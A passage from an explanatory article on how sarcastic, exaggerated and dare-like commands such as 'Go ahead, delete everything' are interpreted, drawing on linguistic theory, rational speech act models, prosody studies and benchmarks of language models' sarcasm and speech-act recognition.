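4. So she is only pretending to give him that freedom, and is contrasting the assistant who would deserve it with the one she has.
5. He concludes that she puts him at the bottom of the scale and has stopped trusting him with deletions.

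This solves the problem of finding the opposite of a command. The assistant doesn't have to choose between "Don't delete everything" and "Delete nothing", because the manager is inverting the trust that normally goes with the permission. It also explains why he should stop and wait, even though she hasn't forbidden anything in particular. Camp's account explains what he should do next better than the hybrid of echo and pretence does, though the hybrid is better at identifying whom she is mocking.

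Barker and Popa-Wyatt argue against Camp that sarcasm can't work like a hidden "not", because a sarcastic speaker ridicules people and a hidden "not" would only change the conditions under which the sentence is true. This is a fair point about sarcastic statements, but it does little to weaken her account of illocutionary sarcasm, because on that account the speaker pretends to perform an act and expresses an attitude by doing so.

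In the later *Sarcasm in Conversational Action*, Camp describes sarcasm as often "a kind of communicative bluff", in which speakers make a point without taking on the usual liability for it. Someone who tells a show-off "You sure know a lot" can claim it was a compliment. Sarcastic questions, such as Camp's example "How old did you say you were?", can be even harder to pin down.

A speaker can't easily defend a sarcastic command by claiming to have meant it literally. If the assistant complains that the manager insulted him, she can hardly answer that she was only giving him permission to delete everything, because she would then share the blame if he did.

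### Why the command isn't a lie or an order

On Condoravdi and Lauer's theory, nobody can lie with an imperative, because uttering one is enough to commit the speaker to a preference. If this applied to the manager's imperative, she would be publicly committed to preferring that the files be deleted, and the assistant would be right to delete them.

One answer is that she makes no commitment. She has spoken the words without doing what people normally do with an imperative, just as someone who reads an order aloud from a novel hasn't given one. This fits the echoic account, since the preference she expresses isn't hers. But then Condoravdi and Lauer's rule covers only serious uses, and the theory needs a way to identify those by something other than the words, which are the same in both cases.

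The other answer is that the manager makes the commitment only in pretence. She is playing a foolish boss who is committed to having the files deleted, but she isn't committed to it herself. J. L. Austin similarly said that promises and other acts that people perform by speaking were "hollow or void" when an actor performed them on stage.

Contradictions give some support to this second answer. The manager can say "Go ahead, delete everything. No, of course I don't want you to!", but everyone hears her stop pretending halfway through. If she stays in character, "I don't want you to, but go ahead, delete everything" is as odd as it would be from a sincere boss. The ordinary rules for imperatives seem to hold inside the pretence, as we would expect if the character were making an ordinary commitment. This isn't decisive, because an echo of someone else's thought should also be consistent, and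 both judgements concern a single example.

The assistant can't call her a liar on either view, but he can say "You don't mean that". Unlike a liar, a sarcastic speaker relies on the hearer to see what she thinks. The case is less clear if the assistant started that morning, knows nothing about the lost files and has heard that the computer is due for disposal. He could then reasonably take the permission at face value and clear the disk. Condoravdi and Lauer define the commitment as public, so it matters what both people could be expected to know. The manager could say that she was joking, but she would struggle to argue that he had disobeyed her.

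### Dares

Someone making a dare uses an imperative to challenge the hearer's nerve. Like the manager, the speaker often doesn't want the hearer to comply, but unlike her, the speaker may be willing to see it happen.

Some dares are warnings. A shopkeeper who sees a boy reaching for the sweets and says "Just you try it" wants him to stop. The boy has to supply the consequence himself, as with a threat whose second half is missing, and the shopkeeper could add "and see what happens". The word "try" helps convey the warning because it suggests that the boy won't get away with it. But the word isn't enough by itself, since "Try it" is an offer when the same shopkeeper is holding out a plate of samples.

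Other dares are invitations. A child in the water who calls "Go on, jump!" to a friend on the high board wants her to jump. This is close to ordinary encouragement, but it is a dare because the friend will look timid if she refuses. Condoravdi and Lauer's theory applies here without adjustment, because the child prefers that she jump.

"Go on, hit me" can be either, and in a quarrel the hearer may not know which. The speaker could be:

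- a man who is sure that his opponent won't do it, and wants everyone to see him back down
- a man who hopes for a punch, because it would give him an excuse to hit back or call the police
- a man who feels guilty and thinks he deserves it

A boxing coach holding up pads can say "Hit me" as a plain instruction. When someone says it in a quarrel, only the man who is sure his opponent won't throw the punch would be sorry to be hit. He may also be the most convincing, since he has to look as though he doesn't care. People may disagree afterwards about what he did. The man who threw the punch will say "He told me to", and a bystander will answer "He was only daring you".

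In the film *Sudden Impact* (1983), the detective Harry Callahan points his revolver at a robber who is holding a gun to a waitress, and says "Go ahead, make my day". Callahan means that he will enjoy shooting the robber if he resists. He warns the robber by claiming to *want* him to resist. Callahan may have that desire and still prefer, on balance, that the waitress get out alive. In Condoravdi and Lauer's terms, he would then have a desire for the robber to resist, but not an effective preference for it. The robber can't tell whether Callahan would actually prefer him to resist, and he gives up.

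The manager's sarcasm works only if her assistant sees that she doesn't mean what she says. But for Callahan's dare to work, the robber has to think Callahan might mean it. If the robber took it as sarcasm, he would conclude that Callahan was unwilling to shoot, and would have less reason to surrender.

Dares are also a risky way to prevent something. "Come closer and I'll shoot" and "Just you try it" both give the hearer a reason to stay back, but the dare also makes staying back look like cowardice. A boy whose friends are watching may take the sweets because of the dare, when a quiet "Please don't" would have stopped him.

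The manager's words can also become a dare. Suppose the assistant, tired of her sarcasm, puts a finger on the delete key and says that he might as well finish the job. If she then says "Go ahead, delete everything", she is betting that he won't, rather than commenting on his mistakes, and he may press the key to prove her wrong.

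## Exaggerated and exasperated commands

An angry speaker may also want part of what she commands. Someone clearing out a garage who points at a heap of broken toys and says "Throw all of this out" probably wants most of the heap gone, but not the car keys she just put on top of it. A parent who shouts "Drop everything and come here" to someone holding a baby wants the hearer to come at once, but not to drop the baby. These commands are hyperbole, exaggeration that the speaker expects the hearer to notice.

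People use other commands only to vent. A man in a dull meeting whispers "Kill me now", someone losing an argument says "Go jump in a lake", and an employee whose expense claim has come back for the third time says "Burn it all down".

One way to tell exaggerated commands from venting ones is to ask whether the speaker could later complain of being disobeyed. If the hearer finishes a cup of tea before coming, the parent can say "I told you to come here", but the man in the meeting can't complain that nobody killed him. Someone who exaggerates is still ordering a lesser version of the same act, such as throwing out most of the toys, while someone who vents isn't ordering any version of it. "Go jump in a lake" is venting even though the speaker may well want to be left alone, because leaving someone alone isn't a lesser version of jumping in a lake.

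The same words can be venting or a real request. An employee who says "Burn it all down" about the expenses department is venting, but a programmer who says it about a tangled piece of software may be asking her team to rewrite it.

### More than she means, or the opposite

Grice treated hyperbole, like irony, as an open breach of the maxim of quality. The maxim suggested earlier for sarcastic commands, that you shouldn't tell people to do what you don't want done, also works for exaggerated ones. The woman in the garage breaks it openly, since she doesn't want her car keys thrown away. But the hearer has to scale her command down instead of looking for its opposite, and he can't tell from the maxim which to do.

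Relevance theorists place hyperbole and metaphor on a continuum of loose use, as *Metaphor and the 'Emergent Property' Problem* explains. They hold that hearers understand loose and literal speech by the same kind of inference, and that the speaker breaks no rule by exaggerating. On this view, the hearer of "Drop everything" loosens "everything" to fit what the parent could plausibly want, roughly "everything that can wait".

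Carston and Wearing (2015), in *Hyperbolic language and its relation to metaphor and irony*, argue that hyperbole is a figure of speech in its own right. They define it as blatant exaggeration of something that comes in degrees, used to express an evaluation. Metaphor changes the kind of thing under discussion as well as the amount. "Clear out this museum", said about an attic, compares the attic to a museum, while "Clear out these ten million boxes" only exaggerates the number of boxes. Rubio-Fernández, Wearing and Carston (2015), in *Metaphor and hyperbole*, similarly describe hyperbole as a shift in magnitude along a dimension already part of the word's meaning.

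Rick Nouwen's *Meiosis and hyperbole as scalar phenomena* gives a test for separating hyperbole from one common kind of irony, which is to add "... Not!" to the remark. Suppose someone has just eaten a cake and says "That was the best cake I've ever had". Adding "... Not!" strengthens her point if she was mocking the baker, but destroys the compliment if she was exaggerating her praise. The test also works on commands. The sarcastic manager can say "Go ahead, delete everything... not!" and still be complaining about her assistant, but the woman in the garage can't say "Throw all of this out... not!" without withdrawing her request.

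The hearer still has to decide how far to scale the command down. Popa-Wyatt (2020) says in *Mind the gap*, building on work by the philosopher Kendall Walton, that hearers use what they would normally have expected. If a woman looks out at a dozen policemen and says "There are hundreds of cops out there", her companion, who would expect one or two on an ordinary day, concludes that the real number is well above that and well below hundreds. In the garage, a helper who had expected to throw out a few toys should now throw out many more, and he scales the command down too far if he stops after one broken truck.

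### A listener who infers the feeling as well

Psychologists have turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. In a rational speech act (RSA) model, a listener works out what a speaker means by asking why she chose these words over others. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates the basic model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If the speaker says "blue", a listener who takes the word literally gives each blue object a 50% chance. But a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", which fits nothing else. A listener who allows for this gives the blue square a 60% chance and the blue circle 40%.

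This basic model can't interpret exaggeration correctly. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)^2*, prove that the model gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal words rule out. If a friend says that it took a million years to get a table, the model can only interpret her as meaning that she waited a million years.

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, made two changes. Their listener infers the speaker's feeling as well as the facts, and allows that she may care about conveying only one of the two. Let u be what the speaker says, s the true state of the world (here, a price) and a her feeling about it. Her goal, g, is to convey the price, the feeling or both. The model has three parts:

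- **Literal listener:** L₀(s, a | u) = P(a | s) if s is the price she names, and 0 otherwise. This listener believes the price and assumes whatever feeling usually goes with it.
- **Speaker:** S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ L₀(g(s, a) | u) × e^(−C(u)). She tends to choose words that would give the literal listener the right idea about g(s, a), the part she cares about. C(u) is the effort of saying them.
- **Pragmatic listener:** L₁(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ P(g) × S₁(u | s, a, g), where Σ adds up the results for every goal g. This listener starts from what prices and feelings are likely, and asks how well each combination would explain her words.

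The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is always to scale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose someone says her new kettle cost 10,000 dollars. The listener knows kettles almost never cost that much. But he also knows that anyone who did pay 10,000 dollars for a kettle would be upset, so naming that price is a good way to show that she is upset. He concludes that she probably paid less but thinks it was too much.

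### Kettles and weather

Kao and colleagues measured the background knowledge separately. They asked 30 people how likely a kettle, a watch and a laptop were to cost various amounts between about 50 and 10,000 dollars, and asked 30 people how likely a buyer was to find each price too high. Then 120 people read scenes in which a buyer was asked whether an item was expensive and answered with a price. These readers rated how likely each possible true price was.

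After the researchers fitted two parameters to the data, the model's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.968. People took a named price as an exaggeration more often when that price was less likely for the item (F(1,10) = 44.06, p < 0.0001). In a second experiment, 160 people learned both the true price and the price the buyer named. They thought buyers who exaggerated were more likely to find the item too expensive than buyers who paid the same and stated the true price. The model's predictions about feelings fit people's ratings less closely, with a correlation of 0.775, but the ratings were noisy. Ratings from one half of the participants correlated with those from the other half at only 0.833.

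The model needed both additions. Without the speaker's goals, it interpreted everything literally, even though it included how people feel about prices. When it treated all prices as equally likely, it no longer reproduced the pattern of exaggeration that people showed.

A year later, Kao and Goodman extended the model to irony in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather* (2015). The 2014 model included only one feeling, that the price was too high. Kao and Goodman first replaced this with a scale from negative to positive, but the listener still took "The weather is terrible" literally on a beautiful day, because a happy speaker had no reason to choose a gloomy word. So they added arousal, the strength of a feeling, good or bad. Both terrible and wonderful weather arouse strong feelings. A listener who knows this can conclude that the speaker said "terrible" to convey a strong feeling,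 and infer from the sunshine that the feeling is a happy one.

To measure prior beliefs, one experiment had 49 people look at nine photographs of weather and rate how a person at the window would judge it and feel about it. In another, 59 people saw the same photographs with a remark, such as "The weather is terrible!", and were asked what the speaker really thought. The table shows how well several versions of the model correlated with the answers.

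| Version | The weather | Negative or positive feeling | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the words and uses only prior beliefs | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Infers negative or positive feeling only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Full model, with arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Best possible, given the noise in the answers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

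In the second row, a listener who sees the weather but doesn't hear the speaker does nearly as well on the weather as the full model. Most of the success in that column therefore comes from prior beliefs. The words help more with inferring how the speaker feels. They can also override the prior, since the model interprets "The weather is ok" as meaning that the weather is neutral even when the prior favored amazing weather.

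### "Delete everything": an invented example

We can apply the same calculation to a command, using invented numbers. A manager tells her assistant "Delete everything", and he considers three things she might want deleted. She may be calm or exasperated.

| What she wants deleted | How likely this was before she spoke | Chance that she is exasperated if she wants this |
|---|---|---|
| One file | 70% | 30% |
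| One folder | 25% | 30% |
| The whole disk | 5% | 90% |

She could have said "Delete the file", "Delete the folder" or "Delete everything", all equally easy to say. To keep the calculation short, we assume that she wants to convey either what to delete or her mood, and that these two goals are equally likely.

1. If her goal is to convey what to delete, she says "Delete everything" only when she wants the whole disk deleted. The probability is 1 for the disk and 0 for the file and the folder.
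2. If her goal is to convey her mood, she chooses by what each command would suggest about it. When she is exasperated, the probability of "Delete everything" is 0.9 ÷ (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.6. When she is calm, it is 0.1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.067.
3. Averaging over the two goals gives 0.8 if she wants the disk deleted and is exasperated, and 0.533 if she wants it deleted and is calm. For the file or the folder, the averages are 0.3 and 0.033.
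4. The assistant weights these by the chance of each mood and then by how likely each intention was to begin with:
   - File: 0.70 × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.033) = 0.079
   - Folder: 0.25 × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.033) = 0.028
   - Disk: 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.533) = 0.039
5. Scaled to add up to 1, these give the file 54%, the folder 19% and the disk 26%, with a little lost to rounding.

The assistant should conclude that she most likely wants one file deleted. The probability that she is exasperated has also risen from 33% to 83%.

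Now suppose she mentioned last week that she might sell the computer. The assistant's starting estimates become 60% for the file, 20% for the folder and 20% for the disk. The same steps now give the file 28%, the folder 9% and the disk 63%. In both cases she used the same words, and one file was the most likely intention before she spoke, but now the disk is the most likely intention afterwards. Under the same assumptions about her mood, the disk becomes more likely than not once its starting probability passes about 13%. An assistant who is slightly wrong about her plans can therefore badly misread her command, and how sure he needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

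The example has no row for a speaker who wants nothing deleted, so it can't represent sarcasm or venting. Adding one is easy, but it requires an estimate of how often people give such commands without wanting anything done, and the answer would depend heavily on that estimate.

It also has a fault that Nouwen found in the 2014 model. The file is 2.8 times as likely as the folder both before and after the manager speaks. "Everything" ought to favour the folder, because people exaggerate upwards from something already large. Nouwen's example is a party where the host expected 30 guests. In his simulation, a listener who hears "There were a hundred people in your living room" infers that attendance was unusual, but not whether it was high or low. He suggests replacing the yes-or-no feeling with a scale that rises with the facts, so that a more extreme remark conveys a stronger evaluation. In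 the manager's case, this would mean assuming that the more she wants deleted, the more fed up she is. Nouwen acknowledges that such a scale doesn't suit every subject. People dislike both very hot and very cold weather, so "It's absolutely freezing" would wrongly be compatible with a warm day.

### From statements to commands

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues model a listener who considers the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as speaking literally, exaggerating or being ironic, rather than her feelings. The listener works out the meaning under each strategy and weights the results by how likely each strategy is. This would suit "Delete everything" well, since it could mean the whole disk if literal, one folder if exaggerated and nothing if ironic. But they compared their model with the earlier ones on the same price and weather remarks, which are all statements.

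Researchers have applied RSA models to instructions, but mostly to resolve ambiguity or fill in missing detail. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017), a program following directions through a building stops before it reaches a sofa, because a speaker who wanted it to go that far would have described the route differently. This kind of reasoning improved performance on the instruction-following tasks tested. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) models an observer who infers a team's goal from its members' commands and behaviour. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) applies the framework to database requests and asks the user to clarify ambiguous ones. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), a study of instruction following, also lists human-robot collaboration among the applications.

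*The Pragmatics of Indirect Commands in Collaborative Discourse* (2017) comes closest to the theories of imperatives, since it draws on the work of Portner and of Condoravdi and Lauer. But it deals with the reverse of an exaggerated command, namely remarks on where something is that work as commands without being imperatives.

All these speakers want something done and are trying to make that clear. No one seems to have tested an RSA model on speakers who command more than they want, or who want nothing. Such a test would need good estimates of what a speaker is likely to want before she speaks. Those would be hard to get from thirty strangers, who know roughly what a kettle costs but not what a particular manager keeps on her disk.

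## Signals of a non-literal command in speech and writing

An assistant who hears the manager say "Delete everything" can use her voice, as well as her words and his guesses about her plans, to judge whether she means it. Researchers have measured how sarcastic speech sounds, but mostly in statements and short replies rather than commands.

### What sarcasm sounds like

Researchers can test how much the voice alone conveys by filtering recordings so that listeners hear the melody and rhythm but can't make out the words. Patricia Rockwell did this in 2000 with sincere sentences, spontaneous sarcasm and sarcasm posed on request. Her 127 listeners could tell posed sarcasm, but not spontaneous sarcasm, from sincere speech. Sarcasm was judged by ear to be slower, louder and lower-pitched, but *The sound of sarcasm* (Cheang and Pell, 2008) points out that such judgements aren't direct evidence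 of changes in the sound itself.

Cheang and Pell recorded six English speakers saying the same words in sarcastic, humorous, sincere and neutral ways so that they could measure differences in the sound. For example, speakers said "He is a superior chef" sarcastically after reading that their boss had given everyone food poisoning, and sincerely after reading about a man who kept winning cooking contests. Sixteen listeners sorted the 576 recordings into the four attitudes, and the researchers analysed the 489 on which at least half the listeners agreed.

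| Feature | Sarcastic speech compared with sincere speech |
|---|---|
| Pitch | lower on average, and less varied |
| Loudness | no reliable difference |
| Tempo | slower, but only in short phrases such as "Yeah, right" |
| Voice quality | noisier, which listeners may hear as harsh or tense |

The differences in pitch were easily large enough to hear. In full sentences, the women averaged 189 Hz when sarcastic and 221 Hz when sincere, and the men averaged 125 Hz when sarcastic and 146 Hz when sincere. In the short phrases, speakers produced fewer than three syllables a second when sarcastic and about four when sincere.

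Listeners still relied heavily on the words. The speakers had recorded 48 sarcastic versions of the short phrases and 48 of the full sentences. Listeners agreed that 56 of the short phrases were sarcastic, which must include some the speakers hadn't meant that way, but they agreed on only 11 of the full sentences. Someone who says "He is a superior chef" in a sarcastic voice, to people who don't know about the food poisoning, will usually seem to mean it. The measurements therefore describe sarcasm that listeners could recognise by ear and omit much of what the speakers attempted.

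Gregory Bryant and Jean Fox Tree doubt that irony has a special tone of voice. In *Is there an Ironic Tone of Voice?* (2005), they compared spontaneous ironic remarks from talk radio with matched remarks that weren't ironic. The two sets differed acoustically only in how much the loudness varied, and only in the most clear-cut cases. When listeners rated filtered versions, they didn't use a set of vocal cues for irony that was separate from their other judgements about emotion and language. Bryant and Fox Tree concluded that people recognise irony by combining many cues, some of them from outside the conversation.

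These results conflict less than they seem to. Cheang and Pell told their speakers to be sarcastic, with some malice, while people on the radio could rely on everyone knowing the subject. English speakers can probably put on a sarcastic voice but often don't.

The vocal cues for sarcasm also differ between languages. Cheang and Pell's next study, *Acoustic markers of sarcasm in Cantonese and English* (2009), found that Cantonese speakers raise their pitch to be sarcastic. Italian speakers raise their pitch and speak louder, according to research reviewed by Lan and Mok (2025). Sheppard and Winters, in *The perception of sarcasm*, call slower speech the one consistent finding, but in Cheang and Pell's English recordings, sarcastic speech was slower only in short phrases.

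### Falling and rising commands

Other researchers have studied how the pitch at the end of an imperative affects its force. Paul Portner and the linguist Deniz Rudin both argued in 2018 that a falling tune commits the speaker to something and a rising tune does not, but they disagree about what. McClay, Keough and colleagues (2023), in *Prosodic realization and interpretation of English imperatives*, summarise the two proposals:

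- **Portner:** both tunes propose adding something to the hearer's to-do list. With a fall, "Have a seat" presents sitting down as the speaker's priority. With a rise, it presents sitting down as the hearer's priority, as in an invitation or a permission.
- **Rudin:** a fall commits the speaker to the hearer's doing it. A rise withholds that commitment and leaves the decision to the hearer, whatever the hearer may want.

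In one of Rudin's examples, a host offers a guest a cookie by saying "Have a cookie" with falling intonation, and can reply "I insist" if the guest refuses. The same reply sounds odd after "Have a cookie?" with rising intonation, because the host had left the choice to the guest. Rising intonation also keeps conflicting suggestions from sounding contradictory. A friend who advises "Work on your paper? Blow it off and go to the beach?" is listing two options to consider, but with falling intonation the friend would seem to have changed his mind.

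The main objection is that people often give permission with a falling tune. In a small study by Despina Oikonomou, which McClay and colleagues describe, English and Greek speakers typically gave permission with a high pitch on the verb and a low pitch afterwards. Her later Greek listening study also used falling tunes. This is a serious problem for Portner, who ties the rise to permission. It is less of a problem for Rudin, who doesn't match each tune to a type of speech act. But he still needs to explain why a host who says "Sure, open it" with a fall seems so uncommitted. Perhaps he could adopt Condoravdi and Lauer's idea that the host borrows the guest's preference.

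*The Consistent Meaning of Intonational Tunes Across Sentence Type in American English* (Sandberg and Cole, 2022) tested how rising intonation affects listeners' interpretation of imperatives. In the first experiment, 45 Americans read a short context, heard an imperative and decided whether it was a command or a suggestion. In some contexts the speaker had authority over the hearer, and in others they were equals. The statistical model implies that a rising tune made the odds of "suggestion" about six times as high, and that equal status made them about eight times as high.

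Listeners also judged whether the speaker or the hearer cared more about the action, a question closer to Portner's distinction. The context changed the odds about 27-fold, and the tune only about 2.4-fold. In a second experiment with 30 people, a steep fall and a steep rise didn't differ significantly on this question. The results fit Rudin's proposal better, since a rise made the imperative sound optional but gave listeners little information about whose wishes it served.

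McClay and colleagues tested whether orders and advice sound different. They had 19 people read 16 imperatives aloud, each once as an order and once as advice. "Have a banana" was an order from an impatient parent to a child who needed potassium, and advice to a friend who wanted a snack before a bike ride. Speakers gave advice about 0.7 syllables a second faster than orders and about 1.3 semitones higher, which is slightly more than the gap between neighbouring piano keys. When 101 other people heard the recordings without being told the situations, they identified 76% of the orders and 66% of the advice, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

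Final intonation explained little of this. All the listeners classified 84 recordings correctly, and 82 of these ended in a fall, including 22 of the 24 pieces of advice. A fall therefore doesn't mark an imperative as an order, though a rise may well mark it as only a suggestion.

In these studies, English speakers lowered their pitch for both orders and sarcasm. They also spoke more slowly for orders, and sometimes for sarcasm. So if the manager says "Go ahead, delete everything" in a low, slow voice, she could be sarcastic or firm. A rougher voice might point to sarcasm, but the studies didn't compare sarcastic commands with sincere ones.

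Wishes have a more distinctive tune. People calling "Jacob! Your lunch!" often start high, step down slightly and hold the note. In *Imperatives with the calling contour*, Jeong and Condoravdi (2017) observed that this tune suits the wish "Enjoy the movie!" but not the offer "Take a cookie!" or the order "Hand in the assignment by noon!" A listening experiment with 400 people supported this observation.

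Jeong and Condoravdi conclude that speakers use the tune to show that they don't expect to do anything more about the matter, not simply to mark a wish. "Get well soon!" sounds friendly with this tune when the hearer has a light cold, but dismissive when the hearer is seriously ill. Someone walking out of the door can use it to tell a house-sitter "Remember to feed the cats!", but not if the speaker is about to add that she'll leave a reminder note.

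### Words that mark the use

Speakers can also add words that show how they mean an imperative. Most of these words have a sarcastic use as well.

| Wording | Usual purpose | Sarcastic or defiant use | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | makes a request or a wish | "Oh, please, delete some more." | fairly far, if the action is something the speaker could want |
| "if you like" | leaves the choice to the hearer | "Lose the backups too, if you like." | fairly far, if the offer is reasonable |
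| "just" | limits the request or makes it sound small | "Just wipe the whole disk, why don't you?" | not far, since it has several sincere meanings too |
| "go ahead" | gives permission | "Go ahead, delete everything." | not far, since it is also common in dares |
| "see if I care" | defies the hearer | "Leave, then! See if I care!" | far, as a sign that this isn't an order |

"See if I care" is the most dependable of the five signals, but it isn't reliable evidence that the speaker is indifferent. A speaker who doesn't mind has little reason to invite the hearer to check, and someone who shouts it in a quarrel usually does care, so the hearer shouldn't take it as permission.

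"Just" can be ambiguous even when the speaker is sincere. Thomas (2021) distinguishes two readings of an imperative such as "Just take one", said about strawberries. It can mean "Take one and no more" or, to a guest who keeps refusing, "All I'm asking is that you take one". Thomas argues that in the first reading "just" applies to what the hearer should do, and in the second it applies to the speaker's act of asking. If the manager says "Just delete the drafts", her assistant may need to know whether she wants only the drafts deleted or is telling him to get on with it.

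These ratings are based on examples, not on counts of how often people use each phrase sarcastically. Cheang and Pell found that "Yeah, right" and similar phrases made listeners much more likely to hear sarcasm, but that speakers could also say each one sincerely and be understood, which suggests why no phrase could be a perfect guide.

A stated reason is often more useful than a marker for telling how a command is meant. "Go ahead, delete everything, I've copied it all to the new computer" is hard to take as sarcasm because the manager has explained why she would want the files gone. If the reason she gives is instead "you've already lost the contract", the command is hard to take as permission.

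### What writers think they have conveyed

Writers tend to forget that readers can't hear their tone of voice. *Egocentrism over E-mail* (Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues, 2005) showed this. In one of its experiments, each of 30 pairs of students used either email or voice recordings to communicate statements on everyday topics, and the receivers had to say which statements were serious and which were sarcastic.

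| | Accuracy the senders expected | Accuracy the receivers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | about 78% | about 73% |
| Email | about 78% | about 56% |

Receivers who read the emails did little better than chance, yet the senders were as confident as those who had used their voices. The receivers themselves thought they had interpreted about 90% of the messages correctly.

The proposed explanation is that writers hear the intended tone in their heads and can't easily imagine the sentence without it. In a later experiment, some senders had to read their messages aloud in the opposite tone before sending them, for instance reading a sarcastic message seriously, and they were less overconfident. The statements had to make sense whether serious or sarcastic, so people probably do better with real emails, where the reader knows what has happened. But a manager typing "Go ahead, delete everything"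 to a new assistant is in much the same position as the students.

Writers can use emoticons and punctuation in place of tone of voice. *Sarcasm and Emoticons* (Ruth Filik and colleagues, 2016) had people rate literal and sarcastic messages of criticism and praise that contained different emoticons and punctuation marks. Emoticons had more effect than punctuation on both how readers understood the messages and how they felt about them. Readers also found sarcastic criticism less negative than direct criticism, and sarcastic praise less positive than direct praise. A winking face after the manager's command would therefore probably signal sarcasm better than an exclamation mark or three dots, though it might also make her sound less annoyed than she is.

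The most explicit written substitute for tone of voice is a tone tag, a short label that tells readers how to take a message. Writers on Reddit and other forums put "/s" after a sarcastic remark, imitating the code that marks the end of a passage on a web page. Other tags include "/j" for a joke and "/srs" for something serious.

Mikhail Khodak, Nikunj Saunshi and Kiran Vodrahalli (2018) used the sarcasm tag "/s" to collect 1.3 million sarcastic Reddit comments for *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*. They checked a sample by hand and found few misleading tags. But about 2% of comments were sarcastic without a tag, while only about 0.25% of the whole collection had one. So "/s" is good evidence of sarcasm, but its absence is almost no evidence that a comment is sincere. Many writers leave the tag out because it spoils the joke.

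A command tagged as sarcastic can still be a real request, as in "Do feel free to check the file name first," so the reader can't rely on the tag alone to decide whether to comply.

### One command, heard and transcribed

A transcript of speech can be worse than an email, because the speaker wasn't writing for a reader and had no reason to add a wink or a tag. Suppose the manager finds that her assistant has deleted a second wrong file, and someone transcribes what she says next:

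- **As heard:** she sighs, says "Go ahead" slowly, pauses, and then says "delete *everything*" in a lower, rougher voice, dragging out the last word.
- **As transcribed:** "Go ahead, delete everything."

The transcript leaves out the sigh, the pause, the pitch, the roughness and the drawn-out last word. None of these proves she is sarcastic, but together they would make most people stop and look at her. If she had said the same words briskly while packing up an old computer, the transcript would be identical.

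An earlier experiment by Bryant and Fox Tree, which Cheang and Pell describe, suggests that this loss matters. Bryant and Fox Tree took sarcastic and sincere remarks from the radio and presented them without the surrounding conversation. In writing, the words didn't reliably lead people towards or away from sarcasm. Another group heard the recordings and rated the sarcastic remarks as more sarcastic than the sincere ones.

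The punctuation in a transcript can also mislead, because the transcriber chose it. If the manager is thinking aloud about how to free up space and says "Delete everything?" with rising intonation, she is only raising a possibility. A transcriber who types a full stop makes it look like an order. A question mark or a note such as "(sarcastically)" would help, but only if the transcriber noticed the tone.

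A longer transcript can make up for some of this. If the line before the command is "That's the second wrong file today", a reader can guess the tone without hearing it. A reader who has only the four words has to rely on what he already knows about the manager and her files.

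## How well language models recognise non-literal commands

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many voice assistants, often have to interpret a command from a bare transcript. Researchers test how well they do with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed answers. These benchmarks can measure three different abilities. Suppose the angry manager says "Go ahead, delete everything" to a program that can use tools, such as a function for deleting files:

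| Ability | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Is she being sarcastic? | Yes. |
| Interpreting | What does she want? | She wants the program to stop, and she is complaining that it was careless. |
| Acting | Which tool should the program use now? | None. |

A program that recognises sarcasm may still respond to it wrongly. For example, it could correctly label "Do feel free to check the file name first" as sarcastic and then wrongly ignore the request.

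Researchers have measured all three abilities, but mostly with statements and sincere requests. No published test appears to give sarcastic or exaggerated commands to a model that can act on them.

### Labelling sarcasm and speech acts

In *MuSaG* (2025), a German sarcasm dataset, a model has to label a remark "sarc" or "non-sarc". One example is "Na das läuft ja mal wieder super!", roughly "Well, that's going brilliantly again!"

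*ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a sarcasm detector that uses only the sound of the voice. It looks for moments when the delivery doesn't match the emotional tone of the whole remark. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine how many sarcastic remarks a detector finds with how often it is right when it reports sarcasm. The scores were 75.3 out of 100 on acted speech, 62.9 on spontaneous speech and 65.6 on the German recordings. Rockwell's human listeners also found posed sarcasm easier to hear than spontaneous sarcasm.

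General-purpose models that accept audio don't always benefit much from it. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni was the best model without extra training, but on the Chinese recordings it detected sarcasm better from a transcript alone than from audio alone.

In speech-act classification, a model has to name the illocutionary force of each utterance. Some speech acts are indirect. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) gives the example of telling someone that the ice is thin, which states a fact but also warns them not to step on it.

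Models often do about as well as people at this task:

- **Computer lessons:** in *DigitalCoach* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled what coaches and learners were doing in each utterance, with an F1 of 0.85 against human labels. Three trained people had an agreement score of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **A game of deception:** in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Gemini agreed with human labels on 72% of 50 utterances. Two people agreed with each other equally often.
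- **Everyday dialogue:** in *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), GPT-4o sorted turns into four types. It scored only 0.63 on directives, lower than on the more common types.

In the deception study, Gemini also labelled 34,882 utterances three times each. All three labels matched for only 40.9% of them, though at least two nearly always did. That may be good enough for counting speech acts in a large collection, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to carry out one command. The categories are also broad, since Searle's "directive" doesn't separate orders from permissions or advice.

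### Saying what the speaker means

Many tests of interpretation start from the materials that Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used to compare models with 374 people. In one irony item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The model has to choose what he wanted to convey from four options:

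- He doesn't want to listen to the arguments.
- He enjoys the fighting.
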